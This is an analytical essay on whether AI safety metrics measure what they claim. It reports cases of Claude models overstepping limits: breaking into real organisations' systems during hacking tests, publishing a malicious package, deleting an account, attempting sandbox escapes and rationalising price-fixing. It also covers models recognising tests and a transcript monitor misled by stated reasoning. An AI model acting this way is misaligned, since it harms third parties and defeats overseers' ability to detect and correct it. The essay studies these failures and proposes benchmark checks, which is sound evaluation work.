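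Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes benchmarks that could no longer easily rule out a dangerous capability. One of the company's danger thresholds is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores below which ruling this out would have been easy, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could fully do the job with current or near-future supporting software, though some thought it would come close if that software were powerful enough. If the 16 were a random sample of staff, up to 17% of all staff could still disagree, at 95% confidence. Anthropic wrote that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". Its older tests of how the model handles harmful requests were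 also nearing saturation, so it wrote harder ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company had stopped running its automated research tasks by September 2026 because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. Fable and Mythos are the same model, with stricter safeguards in Fable and looser ones in Mythos. A test of running online influence campaigns also appeared to be saturated, and it used simulated targets instead of people, so Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive. Anthropic plans to retire a test of designing DNA fragments because high scores may not mean the designs would work biologically, a problem that making the test harder wouldn't fix.

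In CoBench, one of the newer tests, a model gets an old snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages and has to find the causes of problems that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%. CoBench is not saturated, but it may still rank similar models unreliably. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below the older Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff felt that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

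### What Anthropic's alignment metrics covered

In June 2026, Anthropic released the previous pair, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It reported in the launch announcement that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. In the models' system card, Anthropic (2026) rated the risk from misalignment "very low". Anthropic had first written "low" in the card's summary and corrected it on June 25.

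Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published five weeks later, reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests of hacking ability. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January. In all four, the model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret piece of text. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment had left it connected.

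| Model | What it did | How it described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and used a password leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it | Part of a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped after recognising a real company | Part of a replica of the internet |
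| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Downloaded users' data from a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and deleted an account in at least one run | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Took over an outside organisation's machine after trying and failing to abandon the task | Part of the exercise |

The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case on August 4. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in that case too, but the testers had connected it deliberately.

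Anthropic's pre-release metrics hadn't covered these conditions. According to the September assessment, the company had never tested a hacking exercise that couldn't be solved within its permitted scope and that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic acknowledges that even its newer audit has limited coverage of very long tasks. Anthropic had seen milder versions of the behaviour, however. In a simulated business, for instance, Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical, then rationalized it and done it anyway.

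The June score described how the model acted in the situations Anthropic had thought to test, so it didn't measure this behaviour. It was one of several grounds for a rating of catastrophic risk that was supposed to hold well beyond those situations.

Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release is better evidence of insensitivity. The company trained two versions. One practised on tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries, such as impossible tasks that reward the model for giving up. The other did not, and its training also penalised unnecessary questions to the user. This second version did slightly worse on the alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

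Anthropic now considers removing those tasks a mistake. On a new test of biased reasoning, scored from 1 to 10 with lower scores better, the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained on a wider range of boundary tasks averaged 2.8. This gap suggests that the original evaluations were too coarse to detect a difference that mattered. It doesn't prove that the rejected version would have scored 2.8, because that version was trained on only a few early tasks of this kind.

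### The tests Anthropic built afterwards

After the incidents, Anthropic built simulations to reproduce the behaviour. In one, the model attempts an impossible hacking exercise like those in the incidents, and Anthropic counted its severely harmful actions. In another, the model gets ordinary programming tasks that it can't finish without probing or breaking the limits of its sandbox (the closed environment it works in).

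| Model | Hacking exercise: runs with a severely harmful action | Programming tasks: runs with an attempted escape | Biased reasoning (mean, 1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | about 4.6 |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | about 4 |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 1.6 |

The June assessment found Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 similar, but Mythos 5 was about twice as likely to do severe harm in the hacking exercise. The biased-reasoning test would not have revealed this difference either, since Mythos 5 scored slightly better on it than Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its released models in all the simulations, but according to its own figures, the older Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape in 70% of runs. These tests seem to measure partly different things, so averaging them into a new headline score could hide the differences again.

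The percentages don't estimate how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often users give models impossible tasks with unclear permissions.

Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment to "low" in August and kept it there in September. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents, and says its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. Claude, which reviewed the August risk report with access to internal messages, described the decision as "genuinely contested" within the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. None of the alignment metrics prompted the change. The September card credits external evaluators with catching the recent incidents, while the July announcement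 says Anthropic found the first three by reviewing transcripts. Neither account attributes the discoveries to an alignment score.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

Mythos 5 treated real systems as a test and used that to justify attacking them. This is roughly the opposite of the usual worry, which is that a model will behave well because it recognises a test. In July, Anthropic accepted the models' account and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It withdrew that explanation in September.

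The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly read evidence this way in only about 1% of its steps. The researchers also replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet made it abandon the original route every time.

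The model's stated belief also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a model that reads transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the reasoning behind them and about 50% when it couldn't.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) measures more directly whether models recognise tests. The researchers placed GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in a simulated AI company as research assistants and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. The simulation was a modified version of Petri in which another model played the users and produced the output of the computer tools. A judge model flagged a few cases as sabotage, but human reviewers read a subset and found only false alarms.

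To see what might give a test away, the researchers collected records of their own institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They had a model summarise the tasks in these records, then reran the same tasks in the simulation, so any telltale difference would come from the environment, not the task. They showed the Claude models pairs of transcripts and asked which was more likely to be a test.

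On the ordinary tasks, the best model, Opus 4.5, picked correctly 62% of the time, and most models did slightly worse than guessing. On the sabotage scenarios, the models identified the tests with high accuracy, often pointing out that the situation was unusually sensitive. So the environment was fairly realistic, but the models could still recognize the sabotage tests from their subject matter.

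Even the 62% is hard to interpret, because Opus 4.5 may have recognised its own style. Each model judged test transcripts it had produced itself, while the real transcripts all came from Sonnet 4.5. Near-chance accuracy also does not rule out the hidden policies in Santos-Grueiro's theorem, since a model might respond to a cue without reporting it when asked.

The researchers also counted how often models suggested, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning. These figures don't measure how often models believed they were being tested, because models often mentioned a test and then carried on as if the situation were real.

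Souly and colleagues argue that a test may still be valid when the task itself makes the model suspicious, because the same sensitive task would also make it suspicious in real use. The Mythos 5 incident supports the idea that suspicion carries over into real use, but it is hardly reassuring, because the model's suspicion gave it an excuse to do harm.

### Testing a model and testing a deployed system

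In May 2026, a group at Oxford made a more general case against relying on such tests. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is everything built around it (such as instructions, memory and tools) and C is the context, including who uses it and who oversees it. They imagine two medical services that use the same model. One passes on the model's first answer about a drug interaction. The other makes the model ask about the patient's medications and allergies first. Tests of the model alone can't distinguish these services, even though one is clearly safer.

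This formal argument is slight, because nobody can work out a function of three variables from one of them. Its practical importance depends on how much S and C change behaviour. The researchers tested three models under four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts, and had coders rate from 0 to 2 how well the answers helped users check them. Instructions to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, but GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33 under all four sets. A test of GPT-4o under any one set would therefore have predicted its average under the others.

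Anthropic's September card contains a stronger example from a released product. In a test of attacks hidden in material that a programming agent reads, Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate of 9.26%. But its safeguards redirect requests that look like hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests in this test. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. So 9.26% describes the service a customer would get, but says almost nothing about the new model. (The 369 don't prove that the new model is robust, because the safeguards had already removed the most suspicious requests.)

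A safeguard can also be missing from part of a deployment. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback, so they gave no protection there, however well they did in tests. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's later review found no clearly concerning misuse.

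One objection is that companies already monitor their deployed systems through usage data and A/B tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that measures such as clicks and retention show whether a system meets the company's goals, not whether it helps users check its answers or correct its mistakes. They would like this monitoring to be standardised and extended to cover both.

The GPT-4o case supports the reply, because the sycophantic version did better in an A/B test with real users. It also supports the objection, because OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of completing the release by watching early use and reading user feedback. Anthropic's internal monitoring likewise caught rare cases in which its newest model worked around safety filters. Monitoring can work well when someone is looking for unexpected behaviour, but is much less useful when it measures only approval.

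### What a few published failures leave out

Most of these accounts come from the companies whose decisions they describe. METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents and will have access to transcripts and staff. Companies that never search their records, or never publish what they find, don't appear in this evidence.

The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. Anthropic saw a small decline in the released version of Mythos 5, and OpenAI's testers felt that something was off. Neither company reports how many similar signals came before releases that caused no trouble.

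The incidents also can't supply a failure rate. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found six runs with break-ins, or one in 23,500. Infosecurity Magazine noted that this search missed the fourth incident, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering transcripts for METR. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious as these four. But these totals mix different models and include many runs in which the model had no reason to leave its assigned target. The 82% for Mythos 5 comes from a scenario designed to give it such a reason. The chance that it would attack a real system in a future task could be far from either rate.

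Successful warnings rarely become public. Suppose a metric flags nine of ten dangerous models, and the developer fixes those nine before release. The tenth scores well, is released and causes an incident. The public record would then contain one failure and no successes, so the metric would appear to have missed every dangerous model.

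## Checks to run before trusting a score

Testers can find out before an incident that a score doesn't measure the property it is meant to measure. The table lists eight checks, ordered roughly from least to most effort.

| Check | Input | Calculation | Failure | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe two models that differ in the property | A one-sentence definition | Both scores, by hand | They tie or come out in the wrong order | Whether real models resemble either |
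| Smallest detectable difference | Number of independent prompts, expected rates | 2.8 × standard error of the difference | It exceeds the difference that would change a decision | Whether the score measures the property |
| Breakdown | Existing results for each prompt | Rate in each category | One category falls below a floor | Failures on topics with no prompts |
| Null baselines | Fixed replies, an untrained network | The usual score | A baseline scores like a real model | Whether subtler bad models score well |
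| Irrelevant changes | New length, style, judge or test wording | Change in score | The change exceeds the noise between reruns | Cues nobody thought to change |
| Missing arm | Matched harmless prompts | Youden's J | The models change order, or J is near 0 | Resistance to attacks |
| Known groups | A good model and worse copies of equal ability | Difference in score | No separation, or the wrong order | Whether it can rank similar models |
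| Mixing | Stored answers from the good and bad models | Score at several known proportions | The score stays flat, reverses or hits a ceiling early | Faults unlike the bad model's |

Suppose a benchmark has 400 harmful prompts, 40 in each of ten categories, and its score is the percentage a model refuses. Model P scores 98% and model Q scores 95%.

The tester should set the thresholds for failure before seeing any results, because someone who picks a threshold afterwards can usually find one that the score passes. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives epidemiologists the same advice about deciding what counts as a null result.

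### Checks that need no new data

If the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, it fails the first check, because a model that refuses only harmful requests and a model that refuses everything both score 100%.

The next check is whether 400 prompts are enough. For two models with true refusal rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent prompts needed per model is

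n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. To tell 95% from 98%,

n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0196) / 0.03² ≈ 585

A benchmark with 400 prompts can reliably detect differences of 3.6 percentage points or more. The observed three-point gap is just statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02), but a benchmark this size would miss a true three-point gap about a third of the time.

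The formula is a special case of one in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which also covers models that answer the same prompts. If Q also fails every prompt that P fails, comparing them prompt by prompt needs only about 254 prompts. Related prompts increase the number needed. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

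Small safety tests can be very imprecise. Jerry Kaplan, in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calculated that 35 HarmBench questions could detect only changes of 11 to 23 points in how often a model refused. Most of the noise in Kaplan's comparisons came from the models, and only 2% to 16% of it from the judge, so more questions would have helped more than a better judge. (A better judge could still reduce systematic errors.)

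Another easy check is to break the results down by category. Suppose all eight of P's failures are on poisoning prompts, while Q has 20 failures but no more than three in any category. P then refuses 80% of the poisoning prompts, whereas Q refuses at least 92.5% of the prompts in every category. Eight failures would almost never all fall in one category by chance.

Smaller clusters need more caution. If a model fails 5% of the time in each of ten categories, there is a 77% chance that at least one will show four or more failures out of 40. A tester who looks only at the worst category will therefore often see a weakness that isn't there, and should check any apparent weakness with fresh prompts. The breakdown is still worth doing. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found clear changes in two kinds of behaviour after harmful fine-tuning, while the overall score across seven kinds didn't move.

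### Baselines that ignore the prompt

Next, the tester scores some replies that have nothing to do with the prompts.

| Baseline | Harmful prompts counted as refused |
|---|---|
| Always refuses | 100% |
| Returns nothing | 100% |
| Network with random weights, producing gibberish | 97% |
| Always replies "Sure, I can help" | 0% |

A network that has learned nothing beats Q because the judge counts any unhelpful reply as a refusal. Counting blank and garbled replies separately would fix that, but the model that always refuses would still score 100%. If the judge looks only at the reply, all four baselines score about zero on J, because they ignore the prompt and their replies are as likely to count as refusals on harmless prompts as on harmful ones.

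*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known use of random weights as a baseline. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the maps. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps as before, so their maps couldn't show what the classifier had learned. Plain gradients and ordinary GradCAM passed the test because their maps changed.

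"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports a test on classifiers trained with shuffled labels. These classifiers could memorise their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Several saliency methods still drew plausible maps for them, with the outline of the object clearly visible. An edge detector, which involves no classifier, produces similar pictures, and this helps explain why people found the maps convincing.

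Whether a method passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests could depend on how the maps were compared. For integrated gradients, the maps from the randomised classifier stayed similar to the originals when the comparison ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the decision, but the correlation fell to about zero when the comparison included this. Adebayo and colleagues present their tests as a way to rule out methods for particular tasks, and a method that passes could still be misleading in other ways. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using random baselines when evaluating sparse autoencoders.

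Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, for benchmarks of AI agents, alongside their results for the agent that does nothing. It covers whether a task requires the intended ability, whether the scoring detects success, and whether the benchmark's designers disclose its weaknesses. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their scoring, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

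The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability. In one type of attack, the agent has to make a database pause. The scoring program checked for this by looking for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran. This inflated the results by about 33 percentage points. Flaws can also lower scores. After the release of OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to the real websites used in its web-browser tasks cut one agent's score on those tasks by 28 points.

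The checklist also recommends an automatic solver to prove that the tasks can be solved. The equivalent for a refusal benchmark is a set of ideal replies written by hand. If the judge marks some of these wrong, even a perfect model would score below 100%.

### Changes that should not matter

The tester then varies things unrelated to harm, and reruns each model without changes to see how much its score moves by chance.

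| Version of the test | P: harmful refused | Q: harmful refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 95% |
| Same test again | 98% | 94% |
| Different judge | 97% | 94% |
| Shorter answers requested | 98% | 95% |
| Opening line "This is a safety evaluation" removed | 98% | 84% |

Only the last change has a clear effect, and only on Q. 84% is the better guide to how Q will behave with real users, since they don't announce a safety evaluation. P passes, but it might respond to a subtler cue that is still there.

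Kaplan found a case in which leaving a model's step-by-step reasoning on hid almost all the effect of harmful training data. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 answers to medical questions, a known share of which were subtly harmful, and measured how often the model turned down chances to expand its own resources or role. With reasoning on and three-quarters of the answers harmful, the rate was only 1.2 percentage points lower than in a version trained on correct answers alone, well within the noise. The gap was 30 points when reasoning was switched off.

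Operators sometimes shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a model could pass its safety tests and then behave worse in a cheaper configuration. Kaplan therefore recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. The study covered only one small reasoning model, and the problem also appeared with reasoning on once harmful answers made up 90% of the training data.

Kaplan ran every version of each model twice to measure the noise. On the questions about resources, the two runs typically differed by about three points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, which is the number expected by chance.

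### Harmless prompts as negative controls

The first check showed that the benchmark needs harmless prompts. The tester writes 400, each matched to a harmful one in topic, length and style. With the original opening line, P refuses 60% of them and Q refuses 8%, so J is 0.98 − 0.60 = 0.38 for P and 0.95 − 0.08 = 0.87 for Q. Without the opening line, Q refuses 7% of the harmless prompts and its J falls to 0.77, while P's results don't change. Q is much better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, even though P refuses more of the harmful ones.

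The harmless prompts are a form of negative control, a comparison in which the effect of interest should be absent. Laboratory scientists do this by leaving out the active ingredient and keeping everything else the same. Epidemiologists can't usually do that, so they look for natural substitutes. *Long-term neurologic outcomes of COVID-19* compared flu vaccinations given on odd dates with those given on even dates, about 1.2 million in total. The date shouldn't affect neurological health, so a difference would have pointed to a fault in the method. As a positive control, the study also checked that its method detected the known link between COVID-19 and fatigue.

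According to Bots and colleagues, one common framework requires that a negative control have no causal link to the effect in question and that it share the sources of bias that could distort the main result. Prompts about baking cakes would meet only the first condition, so the tester matched the harmless prompts to the harmful ones.

A good result on a negative control doesn't prove there is no bias. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) point out in *Negative controls* that two biases can cancel, and that the main comparison can have a large bias even when the control has a small one. In the refusal test, for instance, the judge might overlook short refusals often enough to hide how many harmless prompts a model refuses.

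### Copies known to be worse

A known-groups test checks whether a score can separate models already known to differ. The tester takes an open model and makes two worse copies, one abliterated (edited to remove its tendency to refuse) and one trained further to refuse almost everything. All three do about equally well on ordinary questions. Otherwise, a score that measured only general ability could still separate a strong, safe model from a weak, unsafe one.

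| Model | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71% | 95% | 9% | 0.86 |
| Abliterated copy | 70% | 5% | 1% | 0.04 |
| Over-refusing copy | 70% | 99% | 93% | 0.06 |

The refusal rate separates the original from the abliterated copy but ranks the over-refusing copy above the original. J separates the original from both copies. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies*, a standard for health questionnaires, recommends predicting the direction and size of such differences in advance. Here, one might predict that each copy's J will be at least 0.5 below the original's.

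In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) ran a similar test on a common way of choosing customer-service agents, in which a simulated customer talks to each agent and a judge model scores the conversations. They impaired one agent to different degrees, for instance by limiting how many steps it could take. Between the best and worst settings, its average task score fell from 0.66 to 0.05, but ratings of customer satisfaction hardly changed. The impaired version that people rated highest, at 4.6 out of 7, had stopped partway through the task.

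A judge that could see whether the agent had resolved the problem did better, separating the broken versions from the working ones perfectly (an AUROC of 1). It was much less reliable with ordinary agents of similar quality. When two agents' average task scores differed by less than 0.1, it preferred the worse one 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for pairs further apart.

### Mixing good and bad answers

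Once the tester has stored the answers from these models, mixing them takes almost no extra work. The table shows the results as a growing share of the answers comes from the over-refusing copy.

| Share from the over-refusing copy | Harmful refused | J |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 0.86 |
| 25% | 96% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 97% | 0.46 |
| 75% | 98% | 0.26 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.06 |

The refusal rate changes steadily with the share of bad answers, but in the wrong direction. Apart from noise, a score that averages over prompts always follows a straight line between its two endpoints, so mixing adds little to the known-groups test for such scores.

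Calculating the score for a mixture of answers from a good model and a bad one is more useful for some kinds of score than others. Suppose a benchmark counts a prompt as failed if any of ten answers is harmful, the good model never gives a harmful answer and the bad one always does. If a random 10% of the answers come from the bad model, 65% of prompts fail. At 30%, 97% fail. The score rises sharply with a small share of harmful answers, but barely differs between a model that is harmful 30% of the time and one that always is.

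In *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018) mixed real photographs with generated ones to test whether each metric for image generators got worse as the share of generated images rose. On pictures of bedrooms, the widely used Inception Score improved instead, probably because it relies on a classifier trained to recognise other kinds of image. The Wasserstein distance barely changed when computed from raw pixels.

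*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) gave the wrong expected behaviour to a growing share of tasks in tests for conversational agents, and its measure of whether each task matched the expected behaviour fell steadily. Detecting damage is different from measuring quality, however. *Litmus* (2026), which proposes a way to generate metrics from a system's code, treats the two as complementary and reports them separately.

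### Which of these checks are standard

Sample-size calculations, negative controls and known-groups tests are established practice in medicine or psychology. The software package *evalci* (2026) applies such statistics to language models, and all its routines are decades old, according to its documentation. Even health researchers don't run such checks consistently. *Psychometric properties of patient-reported outcome measures for health-related quality of life*, a 2026 review of questionnaires for people with a blood cancer, found that studies often compared clinical groups but rarely reported measurement error.

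Null baselines and harmless prompts are familiar ideas in AI, but many benchmark designers still leave them out. Some have begun to report how their benchmarks do on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests agents on research problems, does this and says its main gap is the lack of a comparison with human researchers. Mixing has precedents, but applying it to refusal scores is a new suggestion. Writing down two contrasting models before any testing is also new, as is the sequence of eight checks as a whole. Nobody has tested whether all eight together catch many more bad scores than the easiest three or four.

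### Objections to the checks

A score can pass every check and still fail on the next model. Bodhwani and colleagues tried to correct their judge's scores using some agents, but the correction didn't carry over to others. They recommend repeating the audit whenever the configuration changes. A new model that refuses in a different style would be a good reason to repeat the checks that take less effort.

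Planting a fault on purpose can show what a check overlooks, even though deliberately bad models are artificial. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a program to find faults in the simulated tools that agents use in benchmarks, then tested it on planted faults. It missed most of them, usually because none of its test inputs triggered the fault. Without this test, they might have taken a report of no faults as a sign that the tools worked.

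Testers can also use real faults. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a tool in the τ²-bench benchmark adds data to suspended phone lines, although its documentation says it checks that a line is active. On action sequences designed to isolate this fault, the benchmark rewarded the faulty tool every time and failed a repaired version.

Developers could also train against the checks once they are public, but this is less of a concern for most of the checks because they test the score rather than the model. For example, knowing that a model that always refuses has a J of zero doesn't help anyone cheat. Publishing all 800 prompts would help developers cheat, so the tester should keep some secret and compare results on the public and secret prompts. Training can also undermine a previously sound score, which is another reason to repeat the known-groups test with new bad models.

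### Reporting one number with its companions

People choosing a model often want a single number, and a report can give them one if it also includes the figures needed to interpret it. Miller recommends reporting the number of questions, the standard errors in parentheses, and the difference between models with its own confidence interval. For P and Q without the opening line, the report might look like this.

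| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| **Youden's J, 400 matched pairs** | **0.38 (0.03)** | **0.77 (0.02)** |
| Harmful refused | 98.0% (0.7) | 84.0% (1.8) |
| Harmless refused | 60.0% (2.4) | 7.0% (1.3) |
| Harmful refused, worst of ten categories | 80% | 75% |
| Harmful refused when told it is a test | 98% | 95% |
| J of a model that always refuses | 0 | 0 |

The difference in J is 0.39, with a 95% interval of 0.32 to 0.46. The test could reliably detect a difference as small as about 0.09 between two such models.

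If the only decision is whether to accept a result, it may be better to require a pass on every companion check. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) do this for agents in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*. They leave the benchmark's score unchanged and check whether regrading the saved work gives the same result, whether the agent did the work behind its answer, whether its claim of success is true, and whether repeated runs agree. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes on one benchmark met all four conditions. They don't average the checks, because an invented answer and an unstable one call for different responses.

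J treats refusing one more percent of harmless prompts as just as bad as answering one more percent of harmful ones, which is a drawback in a headline score. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests a month and 10,000 harmless ones that resemble them. P would answer 20 of the harmful requests and refuse 6,000 of the harmless ones, while Q would answer 160 and refuse 700. Choosing P therefore prevents 140 harmful answers but adds 5,300 needless refusals, or about 38 for each harmful answer prevented. (With the opening line left in, the figure would have been 173.) Someone who thinks a harmful answer is worse than 38 needless refusals should choose P, despite its lower J.
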